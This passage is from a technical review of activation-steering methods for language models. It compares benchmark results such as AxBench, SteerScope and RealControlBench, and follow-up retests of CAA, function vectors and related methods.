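- RePS gained 0.633 and 0.879. The second figure is close to the 0.892 that its creators reported for the same model and layer.
- HyperSteer, which trains one network to produce vectors for many concepts, gained 0.584 and 0.913.
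- Spherical steering, which rotates activations without training, gained 0.054 and 0.022.
- AUSteer scored about 0.01 below the unsteered model in both cases.

Feng and colleagues originally tested AUSteer on tasks such as reasoning and mathematics, so its failure doesn't contradict their results, but it suggests that rescaling a few activation entries is a poor way to introduce a new topic.

### Side effects and the comparison with prompting

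To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its metric and take the average:

side effect = (1/11) · Σ (score without steering − score with steering) / range

A drop in relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale adds a loss of 0.2 to the sum. For metrics where a lower score is better, such as bias, the sign is reversed. A combined value of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

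Most methods caused more side effects at higher strengths. At its best strength, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 out of 2 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

Prompting did not beat A-PSR on both measures either, which limits that finding. The figures below are from the test on 50 text concepts, with each rating out of 2.

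| | 2B: prompting | 2B: A-PSR | 9B: prompting | 9B: A-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept expression | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gain in overall score | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

A-PSR has a higher overall score than prompting on both models, which supports Heyman and Vandeputte's statement that PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. But A-PSR also made the answers less relevant, so the choice between A-PSR and prompting depends on how much someone values expressing the concept more strongly. A blunter prompt can also strengthen the concept. One that told the 9B model to include the concept even if the result made no sense raised expression by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51.

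Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and, for each set, looked for a method that beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. With all weightings equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When they favoured weightings concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

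An average can also hide an important failure. Methods that did well on the other metrics did not reliably do well on refusal of harmless requests. Rankings on that metric correlated weakly or even negatively with rankings on most of the others.

The choice of layer probably put the simpler methods at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model, because HyperSteer and two other trained methods had used it. Wu and colleagues had found that the mean difference worked better at layer 10 of that model, scoring 0.297 compared with 0.178 at layer 20. A-PSR, LoRA and LoReFT acted on several layers, so this restriction did not affect them. A better layer could narrow the large gap between the mean difference and A-PSR, but wouldn't close it.

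### How much data the methods need

Trained methods might lose their lead when examples are scarce. Yang and colleagues built vectors from 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled examples and measured each method's gain as a share of its gain with 144 examples. The mean difference and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while A-PSR, ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more to approach their best results.

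But keeping a large share of a gain is little advantage if the gain is small. In a separate experiment with 24 examples per concept, A-PSR still gained 0.914 on the 9B model and the mean difference gained 0.209. On the 2B model the gains were 0.628 and 0.027. HyperSteer's figures are harder to interpret because it trains on many concepts together and may learn from other concepts what a few examples of a new one don't show.

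The experiment with 24 examples used five samples of the training data. On the 2B model, the mean difference's gain had a standard deviation of 0.039 across samples, which is larger than the gain itself. A-PSR's gain had a standard deviation of 0.119, a much smaller fraction of its gain.

Yang and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the mean difference increased concept expression by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58, so less than half of the overall gain remained. A-PSR kept 92% of its gain, and prompting kept all of it. On the 9B model, the mean difference kept 88%.

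### Why the supervised steering vector changed places

SSV came last in AxBench, but in SteerScope it did better than the mean difference on the 2B model. The reversal did not extend to the 9B model, where SSV was far behind in both benchmarks. Both groups trained it at layer 20 with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Several other things differed:

| | AxBench | SteerScope |
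|---|---|---|
| Writer of the training answers | GPT-4o-mini with the concept, Gemma without it | DeepSeek-V3.2 for both |
| Answers that SSV trained on | With the concept | With and without it |
| Test concepts | 500, including code and mathematics | 50 text concepts |
| Choice of strength | Separately for each concept | Once for all concepts |
| Score | Total | Gain over the unsteered model |
| Vector added when steering | Factor × highest detection score × v | Factor from 0.2 to 5, scaling not specified |

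Neither paper explains SSV's low AxBench score, but some of these differences can't account for its higher score in SteerScope. Choosing one steering strength for all concepts, subtracting the unsteered model's score, and training SSV on answers without the concept should all have lowered its SteerScope result. Easier test concepts would have raised the mean difference's score too, but that score hardly changed.

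The scaling of the vector is a more likely cause. Training optimises v for use with a coefficient of 1, but Wu and colleagues steered with v multiplied by a factor f and by the highest detection score M, the largest dot product between v and any activation in their detection data. This gives a sensible strength for other methods because their v has length 1. They let SSV's length vary, so a longer v increases both M and the vector that M multiplies.

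If v has length 10 and the largest activation component along its direction is 30, then M is 300, and even a factor of 0.2 adds 60 times the trained vector, for a total length of 600. With a vector of length 1 in the same direction, M would be 30, and the same factor would add a vector of length 6.

SSV's AxBench score of 0.001 on the 2B model fits this explanation. A method with no effect would probably score higher, which suggests that even the weakest setting may have ruined the text. In SteerScope, the best factors for SSV were 2 on the 2B model and 3 on the 9B model, which would be reasonable if they multiplied the trained vector itself. Running SSV in AxBench at its trained length would test the explanation.

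SSV also did badly on the 9B model in SteerScope. Scaling doesn't explain that result, but the training settings may. Wu and colleagues had chosen them for how well the vector detected concepts, and Yang and colleagues reused them. The likelihood-trained vector that the RePS researchers tuned for steering did far better on the same model and layer. SSV's low ranking is therefore weak evidence against training vectors by likelihood.

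### Contrastive covariance subspaces

The benchmarks favour trained vectors, but a method from October 2026 tries to improve the mean difference without training. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes how examples of other concepts can help to remove irrelevant differences, such as topic or length, from the vector. The method, CCS, has three steps:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre.
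2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations lie from the centre in every direction.
3. Find the k directions in which the target concept has much scatter and the others have little, and keep only the part of the target's mean that lies along them.

The directions in step 3 are the top eigenvectors of

A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)

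where r sets how strongly to avoid directions that the other concepts share. The steering vector is

v = P · (target mean − common centre)

where P projects onto those k directions.

For example, suppose the first axis represents the concept, the second represents an irrelevant topic, and the target's mean is at (2, 1) relative to the centre. Suppose also that the target's scatter matrix has rows (5, 2) and (2, 5), and the average scatter matrix for the other concepts has rows (1, 0) and (0, 9). With r = 1, A has rows (4, 2) and (2, −4), and its top eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23). Projecting the mean onto this eigenvector gives about (2.1, 0.5), so the topic component falls from half the size of the concept component to about a quarter.

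An experiment with ten AxBench concepts supports this reasoning. Taking about 90% of the training examples from one topic reduced the score of a vector without the projection by 46%, but reduced the score of CCS by only 12%. The CCS vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.85 for the unprojected vector.

They then compared CCS with six steering methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

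| Method | TruthfulQA, % | AxBench, 0 to 2 | Personality, 0 to 100 | Emotion, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| CAA | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS, fixed k and r | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

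With tuning, CCS beat every other steering method on all four tests and all three models. It had two more settings than CAA, both tuned separately for each concept. With those two settings fixed, CCS still beat the other methods in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so tuning accounts for only part of its lead. The projection itself raised CAA's AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

In a blind study, 23 people scored 296 answers, and their average scores ranked five methods in the same order as the LLM judge had. CCS scored 1.01, while the next-best method, Linear-AcT, scored at most 0.66. In another test, Qwen3-8B held 20-turn conversations about five concepts. The share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with CAA.

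There is thus good evidence that CCS improves on the mean difference, but not that it rivals the best trained vectors. The comparison leaves out ReFT-r1, RePS and PSR, and SteerScope did not test CCS. Prompting remained ahead on AxBench for all three models but was behind on the other tests, where the prompt was only a short instruction. On TruthfulQA, Gemma scored lower with the instruction than without it.

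The AxBench scores for CCS can't fill the gap in the evidence because they were obtained under different conditions from the original benchmark's: 50 concepts, a different layer, answers of up to 300 tokens instead of 128, and Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. The mean-difference method scored 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B under these conditions and 0.322 in the original benchmark. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only ten AxBench concepts and three other models, so its scores are not comparable with either set.

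### Limits of the concepts, the judge and the models

AxBench and SteerScope mostly test whether a method can insert a topic into an unrelated answer, because they take their concepts from feature labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tend to describe particular words more than abstract ideas. A vector that makes a model mention rental equipment has little in common with one that makes it honest or willing to accept correction, so the rankings may not hold for the behaviours for which researchers developed CAA and BiPO.

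Both benchmarks also rely on GPT-4o-mini for the main scores. In a check on AxBench's judge, five people each rated 30 answers. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. That is adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of concepts if the judge's errors don't favour one method. The relevance rating measures only whether an answer is on the instruction's topic, so a wrong explanation of natural selection can score 2.

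Another limit is that both Gemma models date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters. Prompting improved so much between the 2B and 9B models that the results could be quite different on today's largest models.

Other benchmarks from 2026 cover more kinds of behaviour. SteeringSafety, by Yang and colleagues, tests how steering one safety-related behaviour affects others across nine areas. FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether a method stays reliable under changing conditions, but uses only one steering strength per method.

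### RealControlBench

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering helps with practical tasks, using Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. One test covered five requirements that a program can check: write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!" The prompted model received the requirement in words, while the steered model received only the question and a vector built from questions with and without that requirement. An LLM judge also checked that the answer was sensible.

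| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Prompting | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| CAA | 38.0% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
| PCA | 38.2% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| LAT | 38.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| Linear probe | 39.3% | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| ITI | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Prompting scored more than 50 points higher than steering on every model. No steering method produced the fixed closing sentence, which is unsurprising because adding the same vector at every token gives the model no obvious signal that it has reached the end of its answer.

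PCA and LAT did about as well as CAA here, although they did much worse than the mean difference in AxBench. This is probably because the two prompts in each pair here differed only in the added instruction, whereas AxBench's examples also differed in topic and wording.

Steering compared better with prompting when the models had to use software tools over several turns, but few attempts succeeded. On Gemma, the best steering methods completed 1.17% of 600 conversations and prompting completed 1.00%, a difference of one conversation. On Qwen, the figures were 10.5% and 9.5%. The gap was largest on Llama, where a linear probe completed 7.0% and prompting 4.7%.

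The gains in mathematical reasoning were also small. On 280 problems similar to those used to build the vectors, the models solved between two and nine more with the best steering method than without steering. On a harder competition with 30 problems, LAT raised Qwen's accuracy from 10% to 27%, a gain of five problems, but lowered Llama's from 6.7% to 3.3%, a loss of one.

In another test, Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the models' reasoning without making their answers worse. A linear probe shortened Llama's reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. Prompting Llama to reason more briefly shortened its reasoning by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47%.

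## Retests on more inputs, behaviours and models

AxBench and SteerScope compare many methods on one kind of task. Other researchers have tested a single published method on inputs, behaviours or models that its creators left out. Follow-up work can be an exact replication, a retest or an extension, though people often call all of it replication. An exact replication runs the original method on the original model and test, so it can show whether the published numbers are right. A retest keeps the method but changes the model, the behaviours or the measure of success, so a failure limits how widely the original result applies without contradicting it. An extension changes the method itself, so better results from the new version are little evidence of whether the old one worked as reported. Most follow-up work on steering vectors consists of retests and extensions.

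### CAA, one question at a time

Panickssery and colleagues reported averages for seven behaviours. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at individual questions in 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions about each behaviour, with topics ranging from interest in music to willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues used Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and Llama 2 7B Chat, which Panickssery and colleagues had also used.

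For each multiple-choice question, they measured

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(opposite answer)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues measured m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. If m rises by 2 each time the coefficient rises by 1, the steerability is 2. They call a question anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means that adding the vector favours the opposite answer.

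Steerability varied widely between questions for every behaviour, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. For some behaviours, it had hardly any effect on the typical question. Repeating the search over layers for the worst datasets almost always gave the same best layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the poor results.

The share of anti-steerable questions depends only on the sign of the slope, so a slope of −0.01 counts as much as one of −2. A question can also be anti-steerable without the model changing its answer. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who needs steering to work on a particular input, and the averages in the original paper could not have revealed it.

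### Answer letters

Average steerability can be positive even when steering shifts the answers to half the questions the wrong way. Suppose a question's steerability is s + b when the matching answer is A and s − b when it is B. If A and B are the matching answer equally often, the average is s. With s = 1 and b = 3, steerability is 4 for half the questions and −2 for the other half.

Tan and colleagues found a bias of this kind. The vector for accepting neutral changes to the model's goals worked better when the matching answer was B, while the vector for awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. In datasets with yes/no answers, models were generally easier to steer towards "yes". The letters and the words "yes" and "no" explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

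The bias appeared even though the training data contained each letter equally often, which is the standard precaution. Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter wouldn't help either, because that changes which answer the unsteered model favours, while this bias affects how far steering moves the model.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested the role of letters more directly. They used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people labelled taboo, normal or expected in particular situations. They built CAA vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test. If C now means normal and A means expected, a vector that represents "expected" should favour A, but a vector that represents the letter should still favour C.

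Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vectors' effects mostly followed the letters rather than the meanings. With the original labels, steering shifted the log-likelihood margin between the target and the alternative by 4.63. Under the five other label assignments, it shifted the margin by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter and by −0.97 to 2.18 towards the original meaning. The effects of an ITI variant also followed the letters more than the meanings in the three models where it worked.

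The result depended on the task and the model. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, OK or good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five new assignments. Even on NormBank, Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more when Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols.

Gao and colleagues paired each letter with one meaning throughout the construction of their vectors, so the vectors could easily encode the letters. They also took activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the options. Taking them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, reduced the letters' effect on the probability margin from 0.218 to 0.004. These results are strong evidence against using unbalanced examples, but they don't show how much an ordinary CAA vector, built from balanced letters, depends on the letters.

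### Dataset, model and prompt

Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too. Across the 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.769 between the two models' steerability. When they added Gemma 2 2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlations were high between every pair of models. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

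That conclusion needs two qualifications. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it could stay high even if one model were much harder to steer overall. Each dataset also tests a behaviour with a particular set of questions, and if those questions are unclear or test several things at once, the behaviour may look unsteerable in every model. Testing the same behaviour with independently written questions would show whether the behaviour or the questions are responsible.

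Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They built each vector from questions with a standard system prompt, then added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The correlation between steerability with the standard prompt and with the changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A vector that works with the standard prompt will therefore usually work with the changed prompts, although the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen.

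This is the study's most encouraging result because it means a small test in one setting can be a reasonable guide to others. However, the settings differed only by one instruction added before the same kind of multiple-choice question. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the instruction had changed the model's behaviour more (the correlation was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model when its prompt pushes it towards something else.

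### Prompt types and the geometry of activations

If poor examples cause the failures, better ones might prevent them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with seven types of training prompt that combined up to three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, as in CAA; an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour; and five worked examples. They used 36 of the same datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, and built each vector from 250 questions.

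All seven prompt types moved the model in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. The model moved the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 29% to 43% across prompt types and from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, some prompt types had a negative average effect.

The part of this experiment that used ordinary CAA prompts is a near-exact replication of Tan and colleagues' finding for Llama, with the same layer and data but a slightly different measure. It supports their view that the dataset matters more than the construction method, at least when the change in method is to the prompts.

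Braun and colleagues then found two features of the training activations that predict how well steering works. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each contrast pair's difference in activations. The other was d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues later used to rank layers. Steering had a larger effect, and fewer questions moved the wrong way, when the differences pointed in similar directions and the positive and negative activations barely overlapped along the vector.

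Part of the link with effect size is a matter of arithmetic. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, v the average of these differences and θᵢ the angle between dᵢ and v. Since v is the average of the dᵢ, the average of dᵢ·v is v·v, or ‖v‖². Dividing by ‖v‖ gives

‖v‖ = average of ‖dᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

If every difference has length 10, an average cosine of 0.8 gives a steering vector of length 8, while an average of 0.2 gives one of length 2. Braun and colleagues did not rescale the vectors and mostly used a coefficient of 1, so datasets with low agreement tended to receive a weaker push as well as a less consistent one. The link between agreement and the share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence that direction matters, because lengthening a vector should not by itself reverse its effect.

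More data would probably not improve the weak vectors. Braun measured how quickly the mean difference settles as the number of pairs grows in his longer thesis on the subject, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500, so a vector can steer badly even when adding pairs barely changes its direction.

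The thesis argues that adding one constant vector is too simple an operation for some behaviours. That may be right, but a dataset that mixed several behaviours under one label would produce the same scattered activations, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could be at fault. In either case, directional agreement and d′ are useful warnings because researchers can compute both before steering.

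### From multiple choice to written answers

All of these tests of CAA used multiple choice. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* argues that this is the wrong place to measure success. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* asks for four properties in an evaluation:

- It should use open-ended text, as in the intended application.
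- It should consider how probable the model finds different continuations, not just the one it happens to write.
- Its scores should be comparable across behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the same model without steering.

Examples from Llama 2 7B Chat show the reasons for the first two. With the corrigibility vector added, the model agreed to adopt a more formal tone when the question offered "yes" and "no" as options. When the question had no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In a test of short-sightedness, the vector had an effect that the written answer did not show. The steered model wrote that it would wait a year for a better car, but it had given "immediate" the same probability as "latter", the word it chose, at 39% each. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most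 probable words.

The researchers took the published CAA vectors for layer 13, doubled them, and measured the log-likelihood of answers that GPT-4 had written to 50 open-ended prompts per dataset. The table shows the average change, on a normalised scale, for the half of the matching answers that were least likely under the unsteered model and the half of the opposite answers that were most likely under it.

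| Vector | Rise for matching answers | Fall for opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| CAA, hallucination subtracted | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CAA, hallucination added | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-sightedness | −0.03 | 0.05 |

An ideal vector would clearly make matching answers more likely and opposite answers less likely. The corrigibility vector made opposite answers less likely but didn't make matching ones more likely, and the short-sightedness vector made both less likely. Corrigibility was one of CAA's best results in the original paper, so the effect shrank considerably, although the scales are too different to say by how much.

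This test could miss a real effect, because Llama might become more corrigible in its own words without assigning a higher probability to GPT-4's sentences. In the original paper, GPT-4 did rate the steered model's own replies as more corrigible. Changes of a few hundredths are also hard to interpret with 50 prompts per dataset and no error bars. The study is more convincing as an argument about what to measure than as an estimate of how well CAA works.

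Gao and colleagues came closest to an exact replication of CAA. They ran the public vectors for three behaviours on both original Llama 2 models, using the original open-ended prompts. Three LLM judges scored 918 replies. On 180 of them, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human raters' scores.

Steering raised the average score for hallucination by 1.60 (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44) and for sycophancy by 1.11 (0.57 to 1.75). The score for refusal changed by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18), which is no sign of an effect. On multiple choice, by contrast, steering greatly raised the score for refusal and lowered the score for sycophancy by 0.48.

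The original paper's detailed figures for sycophancy and refusal showed the same pattern, although the paper stated that steering worked for all seven behaviours in open-ended text. Gao and colleagues used different judges and doses, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Thirty-six ways of writing

People may want to steer many traits besides those related to safety. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) retested the recipe for persona vectors on 36 writing preferences, from formal tone to rhyme. A strong language model writes questions and opposing instructions for each trait, and the target model answers. The vector is the mean activation on answers with the trait minus the mean on answers without it. The researchers tuned the layer and coefficient for each vector in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

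Six traits were among the ten easiest to steer in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Six were among the ten hardest in both, including rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole text. This makes sense for a method that adds the same vector at every token, since a rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line. But the model matters too, because some traits, such as emojis and onomatopoeia, worked very well in only one of the two.

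Many vectors also had much less effect when the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Vectors for second-person narration and for headers transferred poorly in both models, while the vector for writing like a tweet did better on the new tasks than on the old ones. A different judge scored the new texts on a different scale, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change in scoring. A prompting baseline would have helped show which styles the models could fit into a summary at all.

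Combining vectors was harder still. With two vectors, the average score for each trait fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. The smallest loss, on Llama, came with a coherence score of only 56. Rescaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept the text much more coherent but expressed the traits less evenly. With four vectors, the output from most methods showed little or no sign of the requested style.

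### Function vectors, task vectors and DoLa

Some of the broadest retests cover steering vectors used in place of examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. Researchers compute in-context vectors from differences between contrasting examples and add them at every layer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on Llama 2 7B Chat.

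Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four tasks with a precise answer (capitals, antonyms, synonyms and capitalisation). In-context vectors were better at making text less toxic and more positive, and function vectors moved sentiment in the wrong direction. But in-context vectors were also less dependable. For sentiment, two vectors built from different examples could have very different effects, even with the same number of examples and the same strength.

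The original papers tested the two methods on different kinds of task, so neither could have revealed this split. Some of the split may come from the settings, though, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not of the function vectors. When they added function vectors at two middle layers instead of one earlier layer, performance on the two style tasks improved by up to 21%.

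In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of function vectors. They also tested task vectors, which replace a layer's activation with one recorded from a prompt containing examples. The tests covered 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each combination of model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations recovered a given share of the five-example accuracy.

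| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, function vectors fell well short of prompting with five examples in almost half the combinations. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers took the best result from many settings on 50 test questions. But the search more than doubled the share that reached 90%, so much of the apparent failure at the default settings came from poor tuning. Task vectors were more stable in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters.

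Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the models' architecture that explained the differences. In one Mistral model, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, or 10% of the total, even though function vectors are supposed to work because a few heads carry out the task. This fits an earlier result from Brumley and colleagues, whose function vectors worked best on tasks where the top heads had the strongest measured influence.

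The study also covers DoLa, a decoding method that adds nothing to the activations. At each token, DoLa compares the final layer's probabilities with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability has risen most. Its creators had tested it only on first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models and reported the best settings for each. On the TruthfulQA measure with one correct choice, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

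One of the two successes was on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, where the test came close to an exact replication. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32%, as in the original DoLa paper. That paper also reported a rise from 41% to 64% on a second measure, the share of probability on true answers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original calculation had treated DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. Correcting this lowers the 64% to 52%, which leaves about half of the reported gain.

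None of these experiments tested CAA. Da Silva and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust any steering result from one or two models, but they are not evidence that CAA would vary as much from model to model. Tan and colleagues found high correlations between models, which suggests that at least the set of behaviours CAA can change might not vary as much.

### Which results have held up, and for which methods

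Steering has changed some behaviours in several independent tests. CAA changed multiple-choice answers about corrigibility in the original paper and in Im and Li's work, and Tan and colleagues found that accepting neutral changes of goal was among the most steerable behaviours. Steering also increased hallucination in written answers, both in the original paper and in Gao and colleagues' rerun. Experiments with CAST and AlphaSteer showed that refusal is also easy to steer in open-ended text when the vector comes from full refusals or from prompts that a model refused, whereas the vector from answer letters failed.

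The next table lists the main follow-up work by other groups. "None known" means that the literature covered here contains no clear case.

| Method | Exact or nearly exact replication | Retest in a new setting | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Gao and colleagues: two of three behaviours changed in written answers | Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues: positive on average, unreliable for single questions | Affine editing, choosing a layer for each input |
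| ITI | Jiang and colleagues: smaller gains with another judge | Yin and colleagues: a gain on Llama 2, a loss on Gemma | Torop and colleagues: reversed signs for some heads |
| LAT | None known | AxBench, SteerScope: weak at steering | None known |
| Mean-centring | None known | None known | None known |
| BiPO | None known | Kirk and colleagues: worked on a 70B model | YaPO |
| RePS | SteerScope: similar score on the same model and layer | Bao: strong on refusal | Versions with only the positive half of the loss |
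| CAST | None known | Mixed results on toxicity, mathematics and harmless prompts | AlphaSteer: graded strength |
| Persona vectors | None known | Subbiah and colleagues: large differences between styles | Subbiah and colleagues: combined several vectors |
| Function vectors | None known | Brumley and colleagues, Da Silva and colleagues: depend on task and model | Jorgensen and colleagues: centred the activations |

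CAA has by far the most follow-up work, so its known weaknesses partly reflect how often people have looked for them. A method with an empty row may be better or worse than CAA. Many of the CAA retests used Llama 2 7B Chat and the same collection of machine-written questions, so the evidence is narrower than one might expect from the number of papers. The researchers also overlap. David Krueger, for example, co-authored the studies on prompt types, on evaluation and on in-context vectors.

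## Whether differently built vectors do the same thing

Very different methods can produce nearly the same vector. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) built vectors for concepts such as London in several ways and compared each with the CAA vector. It also took models fine-tuned to report when someone had added a CAA vector and tested whether they detected the other kinds, with all vectors rescaled to the same length.

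| Method | Cosine similarity to CAA | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres (k-means) | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic-regression weights | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge-regression weights | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Replacing the mean with a median or a cluster centre hardly changes the direction, so anyone who proposes such a variant needs a reason to expect a different effect. The principal component differs more here, though it need not. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that the first component almost coincided with the mean difference for their contrast pairs when they did not subtract the mean first. This follows from the formula Σ + mmᵀ whenever the mean is large.

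The models detected vectors less often as the angle to the CAA vector grew, but they had learned to recognise CAA directions in particular. The test therefore provides little evidence about how strongly the other vectors change what a model writes.

### Why the angle is not enough

Cosine similarity compares two vectors as they enter the model, while their effect depends on how later layers respond. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is roughly

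change in logits ≈ c · J · v

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes. Suppose an activation has two entries and the later layers respond only to the first. Then (1, 2) and (1, −0.5) have the same effect although they are perpendicular, and (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same effect although their cosine similarity is −0.6.

Conversely, two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can have noticeably different effects. The second vector has a component perpendicular to the first that is 31% of its own length, and later layers may be very sensitive to that component.

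Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn the first half of this argument into a proof that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. The proof requires a direction that J maps to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, J has over 100,000 rows and only 4,096 columns, so there may be no such direction. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. It is safer to conclude that the vectors are approximately equivalent on a particular set of prompts than that they are exactly equivalent on all prompts.

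One set of experiments compared steering vectors built from mean differences with vectors built from principal components. It covered five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Classifiers scored the steered texts for each trait, and the average scores for the two vectors differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

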